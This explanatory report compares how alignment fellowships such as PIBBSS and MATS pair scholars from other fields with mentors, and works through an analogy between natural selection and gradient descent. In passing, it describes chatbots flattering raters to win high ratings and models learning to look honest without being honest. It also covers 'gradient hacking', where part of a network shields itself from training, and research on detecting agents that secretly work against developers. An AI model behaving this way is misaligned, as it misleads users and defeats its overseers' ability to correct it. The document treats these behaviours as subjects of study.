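# Mentor Pairing and Research Autonomy in Fellowships That Bring Other Disciplines into AI Alignment

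## The two models and the programmes that use them

Several fellowships pay scholars from biology, physics, philosophy and other disciplines to spend a few months on AI alignment, which is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A typical fellow has or is finishing a doctorate in another subject, the fellow's home field, and may never have worked on alignment. An experienced alignment researcher can give the fellow a problem that colleagues already take seriously, but a trained ecologist, for example, may then end up working as a junior programmer. If the ecologist pursues a question from ecology instead, the answer may not help anyone who builds or studies AI systems. Organisers have tried both arrangements and many mixtures of the two.

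### What alignment researchers disagree about

Alignment is difficult partly because nobody can write down everything they want from an AI system. Developers train the system on something they can measure, such as the ratings people give its answers, and hope that a system that scores well will also do what they want. Sometimes it doesn't, as when a chatbot earns high ratings by flattering people. Alignment researchers worry most about this kind of failure in a far more capable system, whose operators might notice too late to correct it.

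Much of the work on this problem is prosaic alignment, research on aligning AI systems built with present machine-learning methods. It includes most of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and what they compute. Agent foundations researchers study more basic questions about what agency, goals and rational choice are, usually with mathematics or philosophical argument. They want results that would hold for any advanced AI, however engineers build it.

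Which of these is the better use of a talented newcomer's summer depends on what one expects to happen. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024), who helps run the much larger MATS programme, explained a $25,000 grant to PIBBSS, the fellowship with the longest record of bringing other disciplines into alignment. He thought that some of its "blue sky" research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical in futures worse than the one he expects, for instance if AI capabilities jump suddenly or if early AI systems can't usefully assist alignment research.

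A commenter under the post doubted that reasoning. The commenter argued that gradual progress makes alignment far easier and that all the prominent approaches depend on it, so developers will continue with the easier methods whatever agent-foundations researchers discover. Developers would change course only if a warning sign were strong enough to make laboratories pause or a theoretical method were good enough to make them switch, and the commenter thought both unlikely. Clem von Stengel, who led the PIBBSS fellowship that year, raised the opposite objection, arguing that a better understanding of agency and learning would be valuable in many futures, including ones without any sudden jump, and would very likely inform practical work soon.

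Several people in this comment thread were selecting, mentoring or funding fellows, and they ranked the same kind of project very differently, though one thread can't show how opinion divides across the field. "A problem the field recognises" therefore means a problem that some part of the field recognises. A mentor who steers a fellow toward such a problem passes on both technical judgement and a forecast about AI that other competent researchers reject.

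### Two models and five decisions

In mentor pairing, each fellow works with an alignment researcher who helps choose and shape the project. In home-field autonomy, the fellow chooses the question, usually one their home field has equipped them to ask. The two models are the ends of a range of steering, which means any influence a mentor or programme has on which question a fellow works on. Two programmes near the autonomy end were Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers, and the Philosophy Fellowship of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose organisers wanted participants to bring their own research directions.

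Many pairings fall between the two models. In one from the 2023 PIBBSS cohort, the fellow chose the question within an area the mentor had chosen. The mentor began with a general excitement about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. By the mentor's account, the fellow turned this into several project ideas, then picked one of the most promising and carried it out.

"Who decides?" is really five separate decisions, and a mentor may hold some of them while the fellow holds the rest:

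- the question, or what the project is trying to find out;
- the method, which might be an experiment on a language model, a proof or a philosophical argument;
- the feedback, meaning who comments on unfinished work and how often;
- the form of output, from a journal article or a forum post to private advice for the mentor's own research;
- the judgement of success, or who says at the end whether the project was any good.

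Fellows in the autumn 2026 programme at MATS join a stream, a set of projects under one or more mentors with a shared agenda, and streams handle the first two decisions differently. In a stream that builds benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and allow "significant tactical freedom" in pursuing it. A biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude" over the project but keeps a veto to ensure that it is useful and viable. This mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week and will not debug code, so fellows largely choose the technical method too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) comes closer to fixing the method and leaving the question open. It seeks a systematic, theoretical way to explain neural networks mechanistically, and mentor and fellow choose a project together within that approach.

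The other decisions vary just as much. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme that accepts social scientists as well as computer scientists. OpenAI names the priority areas, its staff provide the mentoring, and each fellow should produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows at GovAI, which works on AI governance (the rules and institutions around AI) rather than alignment, have more say over the topic. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*, fellows carried out a project "of their choice" with guidance from supervisors.

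A fellow's home field can also steer their research, even if they have no mentor, because they may still have a thesis committee or hiring panel in mind. Looking back on the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS suspected that academic incentives had drawn fellows toward paper-like outputs and away from quicker forum posts. Its organisers thought these incentives could also influence the choice and scope of projects.

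### PIBBSS, now Principles of Intelligence

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and keeps the old name for its fellowship. Nora Ammann, a co-founder, led the organisation from 2021 until mid-2024.

The AI systems people worry about most do not exist yet, so the founders looked to existing systems such as brains, ant colonies, languages and legal institutions, which adapt and hold together under disturbance in ways that an advanced AI might share. They thought that the disciplines studying these systems already had concepts and results that alignment researchers could use, but that few people on either side had the time or incentive to apply them to alignment. A fellow from one of these disciplines and a mentor from alignment could do this together, with the fellow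 guarding against bad biology and the mentor against bad assumptions about AI. PIBBSS also cautioned that natural systems and AI designs differ, and its organisers professed scepticism about "interdisciplinary for the sake of it".

The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. By the organisers' approximate count, the fellows included:

| Home field | Fellows, 2022 |
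|---|---|
| Philosophy, including philosophy of science | 5 |
| Physics, biophysics and complex systems | 4 |
| Neuroscience and computational cognitive science | 4 |
| Biology, including evolutionary biology and genomics | 3 |
| Economics | 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 |
| Computational social science | 1 |

Six of the 20 had next to no prior exposure to AI risk. Another ten knew of the subject but not its technical discussions, and the remaining four had some technical grounding. PIBBSS conceded that it had done badly at attracting legal and political theorists and other theoretical social scientists. In 2023, too, most projects drew on natural rather than social systems. The evidence from these cohorts about "other disciplines" therefore mainly concerns the natural sciences and philosophy.

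The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Its members had on average about three more years of research experience than their predecessors, and a typical fellow was late in a doctorate or a postdoctoral researcher. PIBBSS admitted a handful of mentorless fellows, who pursued their own projects without an assigned mentor. To offer one of these places, the organisers had to be excited about the proposed direction and have evidence that the applicant could work alone. They judged afterwards that the arrangement had "essentially worked well". Because these fellows were few and highly selected, their experience does not show how an average fellow would fare without a mentor. The organisers had begun to consider the format after the 2022 fellowship, mainly because alignment mentors are scarce rather than because they believed in autonomy.

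The programme has since moved closer to current machine learning, a choice that steers a cohort before fellows meet their mentors. For 2024 it relocated to a shared AI safety office in London, and PIBBSS reported more senior fellows and more projects that engaged with present-day systems. Explaining the shift in a reply to Kidd, Ammann said that after two years she was not entirely happy with the concrete research outputs, and that she had seen attractive theories stall because their authors had no empirical evidence to guide their next steps. She favoured giving roughly 10–15% of places to empirical machine-learning people or projects, and said she would start to worry about the programme's character above 20%. Kidd was concerned that PIBBSS might drift into mainstream interpretability and leave "weird ideas" without a home.

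In January 2024, PIBBSS also introduced a longer programme for people who already have a research direction. It pays its research affiliates a full-time salary for an initial six months, with possible extensions to a year or more, whereas the fellowship lasts about three months.

In 2026 the organisation is running two fellowship cohorts for the first time. PrincInt advertised the summer cohort, in London from June to September, with a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing. The first winter cohort will work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS planned for about 20 researchers there, each working closely with a dedicated mentor. It counted more than 73 alumni of the earlier rounds. The list of eligible fields has grown to include linguistics, media studies and the humanities in general. Applicants do not need to bring a project, because organisers help them develop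 one during the interviews. The flagship programme for outside disciplines thus still pairs fellows with mentors, but gives them considerable room to pursue their own questions. PrincInt also collaborates on a summer fellowship with Iliad, whose *Announcement* describes individual, mentored research in technical alignment.

### MATS as the point of comparison

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the large apprenticeship programme that Kidd and his commenters compared with PIBBSS. It planned its biggest cohort yet for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and has moved to three cohorts a year. It welcomes applicants from all backgrounds, but it organises the work around mentors' agendas, and mentors rank the applicants they want. Kidd said the difference is that MATS selects people to fit established mentors' preferences "rather than on the basis of their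 original research ideas". He also thought its ten weeks too short to train "Connectors", his term for people who link exploratory theory to experiment, and put the ideal at 12 to 24 months. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure doesn't measure the quality of their research. The two programmes also admit different people, so any gap between their results could come from the intake as easily as from the mentoring. A PIBBSS mentor who works on mechanistic interpretability commented under Kidd's post that PIBBSS is likely to take fellows whom MATS would turn down, and that highly selective programmes probably lose intellectual variety.

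### Relevance, novelty and satisfaction

Organisers, mentors and fellows repeatedly report on three measures. Relevance is how closely a project relates to a problem whose solution would make AI systems safer. Novelty is how much its questions and methods differ from those alignment researchers already use, so a technique every physics student learns can still count as novel. Satisfaction is how fellows and mentors rate their experience, regardless of the quality of the research.

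A project can easily be novel without being relevant, since almost any topic from a distant discipline will be new to alignment researchers. A competent extension of an established line of interpretability research, on the other hand, may help with a recognised problem but offer little that is new. Work on a familiar subject can still be novel, however, and the interpretability mentor who answered Kidd argued that unusual ideas are as welcome in that subfield as anywhere else.

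In 2022, the projects most directly relevant to alignment were also harder to make progress on. About half of that summer's projects dealt with agent foundations, complex systems or digital minds, where the questions resemble those that philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists already ask. Roughly half of these projects gained what PIBBSS called research momentum, but the organisers acknowledged that any benefit to safety would be mostly indirect. Five other projects dealt with the foundations of prosaic alignment, which the organisers considered closest to practical alignment strategies. These projects progressed more unevenly, and their mentors were less excited by the results. The contrast is only suggestive, because there were few projects and the organisers and mentors judged them. Still, a programme could raise its success rate by steering fellows toward familiar questions,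 but this could make its research less directly relevant to safety.

Mentors' satisfaction is an even weaker indicator of research results. In 2022, mentors listed fresh perspectives on their own thinking and the chance to meet future collaborators among the main benefits, and a project can provide both without producing a result. Most mentors who answered the survey considered the summer at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, but the fellowship's organisers said the main thing to improve was how little research output fellows had to share with others.

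## How fellows, mentors and questions are matched

Before a fellow begins work, organisers and mentors have usually ruled out most of the questions the fellow might have asked. Mentors do some of this openly, by giving fellows a list of projects. Much of it happens during admission, when applications that no mentor wants go no further.

### From application to project at PIBBSS

A total of 121 people applied for the first PIBBSS fellowship in 2022. PIBBSS invited about 60 of them to complete a work task and about 40 to an interview. Twenty people, roughly one applicant in six, accepted a place.

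Mentors' interests also influenced which topics looked promising. Two of the organisers asked mentors which other disciplines interested them and condensed the answers into a map of six research areas. One was evolutionary selection and another was social and economic coordination. Applicants whose questions fell within one of the six areas presumably had a better chance of finding an interested mentor.

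By 2024, PIBBSS had several stages of selection. Board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew PIBBSS well read the CVs and letters, and later judged trial work that included a research proposal. Interviews and mentor matching came next. Mentors had the final say over summer fellows, so an applicant approved by the whole selection committee could still be turned down if no mentor wanted to supervise the project.

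The procedure for the 2026 Cape Town cohort puts less weight on a finished idea. PIBBSS asked applicants for a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words by 20 July, with work samples optional. Applicants were to discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor during the interview rounds that followed. PIBBSS then planned to make its final decisions by mid-September.

This helps applicants who have never read an alignment paper and would struggle to write a good proposal alone. It also makes the steering harder to see. A linguist might start the interviews with a question about how children learn grammar and finish with a proposal about training language models, and nobody could say exactly who had changed it. Organisers who already have a proposal can look for a mentor who suits it, but a proposal written after the mentor is chosen will probably suit the mentor.

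### A set agenda, a joint project or no mentor

One stream in the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship left fellows little choice of question. Its mentor, Vanessa Kosoy, was recruiting for the Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Agenda, whose researchers use the theory of how agents learn to seek mathematical guarantees about AI systems. Applicants needed a strong mathematical background and experience proving original theorems, and PIBBSS could also apply its own admission criteria. Fellows would choose a project from Kosoy's list and work on it alone or in a group. In a typical project, the fellow takes an existing idea from the agenda and explains it in more detail or more rigorously for an online forum, perhaps proving some first results.

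A mathematician in this stream uses the methods of their own field but does not choose the question. Kosoy favours this arrangement because she believes that the agenda is the best remaining hope of a technical solution to alignment, and that it has many problems ready for people to work on in parallel. If she is right, fellows would waste the summer by looking for new questions. Someone who doubts the agenda would see the same summer as a bet on one researcher's judgement. Kosoy had planned a separate mentorship programme for the agenda, but she lacked the funding and pointed interested people to PIBBSS instead. An interdisciplinary fellowship can therefore end up hosting a set agenda partly because there is no other place to train people in it.

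In a jointly developed project, the mentor and the fellow each contribute part of the idea, and either can refuse a version they dislike. In the 2023 neuroscience project, for example, a fellow turned a mentor's general enthusiasm into a specific plan. In the more theoretical projects of 2022, PIBBSS nudged fellows toward the versions of their disciplines' questions most relevant to alignment, an influence it called "gentle selection pressure". This light steering worked where the two fields already shared a vocabulary. A mentor and a fellow who don't share one have to agree on what the question means before they can negotiate over it.

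The fellows with the most autonomy were those PIBBSS accepted without a mentor in 2023. Most of that year's 11 mentors took one fellow and some took two, which suggests that between two and five of the 18 fellows had no mentor. PIBBSS wanted evidence that these applicants could work independently and a research direction that excited its organisers. The organisers were satisfied with the arrangement and thought it could relieve part of the shortage of mentors, but they did not publish separate ratings for mentored and mentorless projects.

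The organisers can still veto a topic that doesn't excite them, but they are not looking for help with their own research, so they can accept an idea that fits no mentor's agenda. However, they may be worse than a specialist at judging whether the idea will work, and the fellow then has no specialist to consult every week.

In August, MATS (2026) opened applications for a longer programme with similar conditions, a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers who want a high degree of independence. It will take up to 30 people a year. One track, Bridge, is for researchers from adjacent fields who need time to build a record in AI safety, and MATS warns that it does not suit people new to research. Applicants for another track, a two-year staff position, must submit a research plan and their strongest evidence that they can make progress on an open-ended problem.

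Residents work independently, but a panel of MATS staff and advisers reviews their work and plans at the end of each block of the Residency. A resident may therefore have to defend an unusual question several times, whereas a mentorless PIBBSS fellow needed approval only once, for a single summer. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. The "adjacent fields" that MATS names, such as machine learning, policy and governance, are fairly close to AI safety.

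### How MATS mentors set or negotiate projects

In the main MATS fellowship, applicants commit to a mentor's agenda before they choose a project. For the winter cohort starting in January 2027, applicants first submit a general application, and those who advance choose streams and answer questions specific to each. They may also need to submit a longer research proposal for some streams. In the empirical track, which covers experiments with machine-learning models, applicants must first pass standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Mentors then review applications to their streams, often with interviews or work tests, and the final match is based on rankings by both mentors and applicants.

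According to *Applying to MATS*, a guide to the summer 2026 round, most fellows work on an independent project that they define with their mentor in the early weeks of the program. How they do this varies a good deal between streams.

The autumn 2026 MATS stream run by mentors at Anthropic, the AI company, begins with a session where mentors pitch projects and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences, and they receive an assignment at the start of the second week. The mentor who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions at its milestones. A fellow's own idea would presumably need a mentor to adopt it.

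The winter stream from LawZero, a research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-leads, has a similar timetable. According to MATS's *LawZero*, mentors present projects in the first week, and fellows explore them by, for example, replicating a paper or building a small demonstration. By the end of the second week, fellows and mentors agree on a project based on interest, feasibility, relevance to safety, the state of the literature and the expertise on each side. Ideally, the project leads to a paper at a machine-learning conference, which the mentors use as a rough measure of feasibility. A question better suited to a biology journal would be at a disadvantage, even if the answer helped to make AI systems safer. The mentors expect fellows to write and run code about as independently as a computer science graduate student, but they do not expect independence in research.

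In the MATS listing, another mentor proposes concrete projects for teams of two or three and tells applicants not to expect to work on their "own research idea". In *George Robinson*, the description of his winter 2026 stream, Robinson gives fellows time to work on a few problems and expects them to settle on one by the third week. He also prefers applicants who can do productive research before anyone has stated the problem formally, so a fellow who chooses from a mentor's problems can still have plenty to work out.

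Fellows can also gain control over a project as it progresses. In one stream on detecting AI agents that secretly work against their developers' intentions, all fellows join the same project, but the mentor gives them a lot of freedom in daily decisions and in setting direction. The mentor hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than the mentor does, according to MATS. A fellow who had no say over the question in September could be setting the project's direction by November, though any idea from the fellow's home field would then have to fit a project already under way.

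### What programmes do when mentors are scarce

PIBBSS considered a mentorless format mainly because mentors were scarce. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, it tentatively proposed running part of the programme with less mentoring or none, though the organisers thought this would be hard to do well. They wanted to use mentors' hours more efficiently and compensate for the reduced mentoring with help from staff, other fellows and junior AI researchers.

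A shortage of mentors can also lead to more steering. The same proposal mentioned programmes for people at different levels of seniority, supported by "better-scoped projects", which somebody other than the fellow would normally have to scope. Busy mentors can also save time by narrowing fellows' choices. A mentor can write one list of problems for several fellows, as Kosoy does. The mentor with a single shared project holds two calls a week for the whole stream, which takes less time than meeting each fellow separately.

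A programme's approach probably depends on whom it can recruit. In 2022 the PIBBSS fellows with little research experience had a harder time, and the organisers thought more structure would have helped them. PIBBSS became less willing to accept people without graduate-level research experience, and the next year's more experienced cohort included the mentorless fellows. Researchers who already know how to run a project need less of a mentor's time than beginners do, so a programme that admits beginners without adding mentors has good reason to give them a defined problem.

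Scarcity may also explain some of the freedom fellows have at MATS. The biosecurity mentor who will not debug code says in the listing that their strength is strategic direction rather than hands-on machine learning, so the fellow makes the technical decisions whether or not they want to.

### Proposals that never become projects

Mentors can most easily judge proposals close to their own work, and they have reason to prefer fellows who can help with it. A proposal that falls between several agendas may mildly interest every mentor but be no one's first choice. It can then be rejected without anyone deciding it is a bad idea, and because the research is never done, the programme never learns whether rejecting it was a mistake.

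Competition makes this more likely. MATS selects only about 4–7% of applicants and says that the strongest have research experience or skills relevant to their chosen stream. The programme is open to all backgrounds, but MATS says its largest track, the empirical one, is for people whose main tool is machine-learning engineering. A biologist can enter by learning to run experiments on language models, but may not get to work on the question they brought from biology. A few streams look for skills from other fields. One that builds simplified mathematical theories of deep learning asks for experience with statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics.

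*Are the composite weights right?* (2026), an analysis of MATS admissions, gives figures for how much an unfamiliar background lowers an applicant's score. The analysis is unsigned and appears on a website separate from the programme's own, so the figures need caution. By its account, the empirical track in summer 2026 multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 if their experience matched the chosen streams directly, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Research skills made up half of the total, so an applicant with distant experience but otherwise full marks would have received 80% of the maximum score.

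The analysis concluded that these multipliers were close to optimal, because changing them barely improved its predictions of which applicants mentors would rank. It used 480 applicants who had reached the mentors, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. But "optimal" here means good at predicting mentors' choices. If mentors undervalue researchers from distant fields, a score that predicts those choices well will be too low for those researchers. The analysis also tried only multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so it never tested removing the discount.

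In the same study, however, an applicant's mathematics score helped to predict whether mentors ranked them, while their score for machine-learning engineering did not. This suggests that mentors were not simply picking the most experienced engineers, and that a mathematically strong outsider who reached them had a reasonable chance. It does not show that engineering skill was unimportant, because earlier stages had already removed many weaker applicants.

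Applicants who get in may not work in the area they most wanted. *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), an unsigned analysis from the same website, counted 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026. Of these, 40 joined their first-choice stream, while 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. Another 18 joined a stream that was not on their preference list, often because they had not submitted a list. Someone with a question from another discipline who is moved from their first choice to their fifth could lose the only mentor interested in that question.

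There are good reasons to let mentors choose anyway. A mentor who wants a project will probably give it more attention, and may know that others have tried the idea and failed. A group of mentors with different tastes can also let in more variety than one committee. In a public exchange in 2024, Adam Scholl asked whether PIBBSS would admit people like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work Scholl thought had not depended much on quick feedback from existing systems. A member of the PIBBSS leadership answered that it would. PIBBSS had designed the summer fellowship to support more varied research, and mentors made the final decisions. Its selection of longer-term affiliates followed its own staff's research tastes more closely.

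This defence works only if the mentors differ in what they study. Ten mentors who all study interpretability may disagree about the best applicant and still pass over an anthropologist. A programme that wants proposals from anthropology would do better to recruit one mentor who can judge them, or reserve a few places that do not require a mentor's approval.

### A hypothetical biologist on three routes

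In 2023, PIBBSS hosted a fellow who drew on research into predatory army ants to study groups of language models. Suppose that an evolutionary biologist who studies mimicry also wants to work on alignment. Harmless hoverflies look like wasps because many birds avoid anything with yellow and black stripes. The biologist wants to know when looking dangerous benefits an animal more than being dangerous, given an observer who can check only appearances. AI developers face a related problem when they train a system on people's ratings, because the system may learn to look honest instead of being honest.

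She first considers a stream like Kosoy's, which admits only theorists who have proved original theorems. If she qualifies, she picks from the mentor's list and perhaps spends the summer turning a sketched argument about learning agents into a full proof. The mentor or PIBBSS could reject her application, but she would have no reason to submit the question about mimicry, so nobody would need to reject it.

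On the joint route, she describes her work in an interview and meets a mentor who trains language models. The mentor points out that human raters are like the birds, since they notice whether an answer sounds confident more easily than whether it is correct. They agree to test whether a model trained against a weak grader learns the outward signs of a good answer before it learns to give good answers. The experiment is manageable in three months if she can code or has help. The organisers could turn her down after any interview, and the project would end if every suitable mentor declined it.

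She would also lose part of her original question. Mimicry protects hoverflies less as they become more common, because birds that keep eating harmless striped insects stop avoiding the stripes. An experiment on a single model could not reproduce this effect, because it has no population of mimics.

Without a mentor, she could keep studying populations. She might propose a mathematical model of a market in which honest and deceptive AI systems compete for users who can test only a few of them, and ask how common deception can become before it stops being an advantage. The organisers could refuse her a place if the idea did not excite them or if they doubted that she could work alone. A strong publication record would help only with the second concern. Once she was admitted, no mentor could veto the question. But she would also have no mentor to warn her in the second week that a company can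 copy a successful AI system overnight, unlike a hoverfly, so her model might need a different account of how deception spreads.

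## Which ideas from other fields reach alignment problems

Transfer means using a concept, method or result from one field to make progress on a problem in another. For example, a biologist who studies mimicry may want to use evolutionary theory to explain what happens when developers train a language model. The first PIBBSS cohort, in 2022, had trouble with transfer. It worked more reliably for general questions about agents and minds than for questions about current machine-learning systems.

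### Six areas of work in 2022

After the first fellowship, PIBBSS sorted the projects into six areas. The counts are approximate, and some projects had more than one fellow.

| Area | Fellows | Projects | What the projects were about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 | What agency, optimisation and cognition are |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 | How systems with many interacting parts adapt |
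| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 | How brain-like algorithms work, and whether digital minds have moral status |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 | Interpretability, deception, the learning of human values and similar topics in present machine learning |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 | Effects of AI on knowledge and society |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 | Experiments and engineering with machine-learning systems |

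The organisers judged that projects in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made valuable progress most consistently. About half of the nine projects in these areas, so four or five, gained momentum. PIBBSS published no comparable figure for the five projects on prosaic foundations, so the size of the gap is unknown. If two of those five did well, one more success would have given prosaic foundations the higher success rate.

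The projects that most excited the organisers included one on how brains shape their own rewards, one that described goal-directed behaviour with the mathematics of dynamical systems, and one on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. PIBBSS thought that at least six to ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress.

The prosaic alignment projects that did well tended to have fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS called the correlation strong, but with only five projects, one or two fellows could account for it. Fellows who knew machine learning may also have been better at picking a project they could finish.

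### Why a shared vocabulary helps, and what it costs

The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. Decision theorists ask what it means for an agent to choose rationally, and agent-foundations researchers ask almost the same question in much the same words. A decision theorist can therefore start work in the first week of the fellowship, and the mentor can follow the argument without learning a new subject.

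Fellows on prosaic projects had to build much of the vocabulary themselves. The organisers gave the example of using evolutionary theory to explain a particular phenomenon in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They thought this work was held back because it lacked a "much richer understanding of isomorphism", meaning an account of which parts of one system play the same role as which parts of the other. Without that account, a biologist and an engineer can both use the word "selection" for a long time before they notice that they mean different things.

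The ideas that transfer more easily mostly affect safety indirectly, as PIBBSS acknowledged. A result in agent foundations or complex systems may help people foresee how an advanced AI would behave, or inform later research on interpretability or on specifying what an AI should do. Someone else then has to turn the result into a change in how developers build or test a system. The hypothetical experiment on mimicry could affect safety more directly, since a developer who learned that a model was copying the outward signs of good answers could change the grader the same month.

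The 2022 pattern has another possible explanation, which the organisers did not offer. A philosopher who clarifies the idea of rational choice is still doing philosophy, for a new audience. Such a project can go well partly because little has to transfer, and because a mentor can easily recognise good work in a familiar style. If so, "most consistent progress" reflects how close the two fields already were as well as how useful one was to the other.

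PIBBSS responded by planning more teaching on machine-learning algorithms and interpretability, and by giving more weight to prior machine-learning experience when choosing fellows for prosaic projects. The extra teaching doesn't narrow the pool of fellows. The change in selection would probably also raise the success rate, but it would make an ecologist who has never trained a network less likely to be chosen for these projects.

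### Natural selection and gradient descent

The example from evolutionary theory is worth working through, because researchers have since supplied much of the missing correspondence.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a large model has in the billions. During training, the developer measures how badly the network does on some examples and calls this number the loss. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it fastest. Then it repeats the process with new examples. In symbols, each step changes the weights θ by

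Δθ = −η ∇L(θ),

where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in every direction, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness. Heredity has a clear counterpart in neural network training, since each step slightly alters the weights from the previous step, much as offspring inherit a parent's genome with a few mutations. Fitness corresponds to a low loss. Variation is harder to match, because a developer usually trains only one network, which leaves no others to select from.

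One way round this is to create the variation artificially. An engineer can repeatedly copy the network, change the copy's weights at random by tiny amounts, and usually keep whichever version scores better. Most of each random change is irrelevant to the score and cancels out over many rounds, so on average the network moves down the slope of the loss. Grimmer, a philosopher at Yale, recounts in *Direct From Darwin* (2026) that Whitelam and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021. But they used a rule from statistical physics to decide which mutations to keep, and Grimmer complains that this is of no scientific use to an evolutionary biologist.

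Grimmer starts from population genetics instead. Biologists have long described the change in a population's average traits with an equation published by Russell Lande in the 1970s:

Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the average trait, W̄ is average fitness, and G is the heritable variance, or how much individuals differ in ways they pass on. Suppose the beaks in a population of birds average 10 mm deep, with a heritable variance of 1 mm², and each extra millimetre of average depth raises the logarithm of average fitness by 0.2. The average beak will deepen by 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 mm in a generation. If the heritable variance were twice as large, it would deepen by 0.4 mm.

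The two equations have the same form. Selection moves the average up the slope of fitness, just as gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and the population's variance corresponds to the learning rate. With many traits, G also describes which traits vary together, so a population can move quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Plain gradient descent uses the same learning rate in every direction, but Grimmer shows that several more elaborate training methods that rescale the step in each direction also fit the evolutionary equation.

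Populations also change by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Grimmer follows small groups within a large population and works out how much each group's average must wander at random for the books to balance. To a first approximation,

W = μ²I − (Vₙₑₓₜ − V),

where W is the variance of the random movement, μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each direction (I only marks that it adds the same in all of them), V is the group's own variance now, and Vₙₑₓₜ is its variance in the next generation. If mutation adds more spread than the group's variance gains from one generation to the next, the remainder has to appear as a random shift of the whole group. When the group's variance stays constant, all of the spread that mutation adds becomes drift. Ordinary training has randomness too, because each step uses a small random sample of the data, but nothing forces that randomness to obey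 this equation. A normal training run therefore resembles evolution without being a faithful simulation of it.

Some parts of evolution have no counterpart. Grimmer's derivation covers asexual populations, whereas sexual species shuffle their genes in every generation. The shuffling matters because some genes can raise their own odds of being inherited. Each version of a gene normally has a 50% chance of reaching any given sperm or egg, but male mice can carry a cluster of genes called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so reaches far more than half of the offspring. Recombination breaks up groups of genes that would otherwise be inherited together, which makes such clusters harder to sustain.

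Alignment researchers have worried about "gradient hacking", in which part of a neural network protects itself from being changed by training. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, explored how this compares with the biological conflict as a PIBBSS fellow, with the alignment researcher Beth Barnes as her mentor. The comparison is limited because a weight doesn't leave copies of itself in proportion to its own success. Gradient descent adjusts it according to its effect on the loss of the whole network, so there is no chance process that a part could bias in its own favor. Researchers can take from biology the idea of looking for self-protecting parts, but not the mechanism. Elmore later published the background but left the deeper work unpublished, partly because everyone involved was busy and partly because it did not seem very relevant to where machine learning was going.

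Even where the correspondence is exact, we may not learn much about safety from it. It rests on the Price equation, which Grimmer calls foundational but tautological. As *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) explains, the equation splits the change in a trait's average into two terms. The selection term measures how strongly the trait is associated with fitness, and the other covers changes between parent and offspring, such as mutation. Suppose the trait is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and fitness is the ratings people give it. If flattering versions get higher ratings, selection will increase flattery. Alignment researchers already knew this, and they can find out only by experiment how strongly flattery and ratings are associated in a particular system.

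In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), Frank used one formula to describe an even wider range of processes, from natural selection to Bayesian updating. The formula splits every change into a force, a metric that rescales the force, a bias and noise. Grimmer objects that this sorts algorithms into parts without showing which biological mechanism could produce them. By Grimmer's own account, *Direct From Darwin* introduces no new training method either, and it mainly benefits biologists, who can now use standard training algorithms to simulate evolution. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues linked networks whose loss barely changes when their weights are disturbed to "survival of the flattest", the finding that populations with high mutation rates favour robustness over peak fitness. Grimmer again emphasises what evolutionary theory gained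 from this work.

PIBBSS was therefore right that the correspondence was missing in 2022, but a fellow who had it would still have needed to get from an equation about averages to a claim about honesty or deception in a trained model.

### What a mentor could correct early

A mentor who knows machine learning could save this fellow several weeks. The most useful question is which biological process training is supposed to resemble. In a well-known argument, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception, so an AI trained toward one goal may end up pursuing another. This argument compares training with evolution over many generations, but training could also be compared with what one animal learns in its lifetime.

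Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a misleading comparison for AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. Pope points out that the animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning, then die, and everything they learned is lost. Evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. A training run, by contrast, stores what the network learns directly in its weights.

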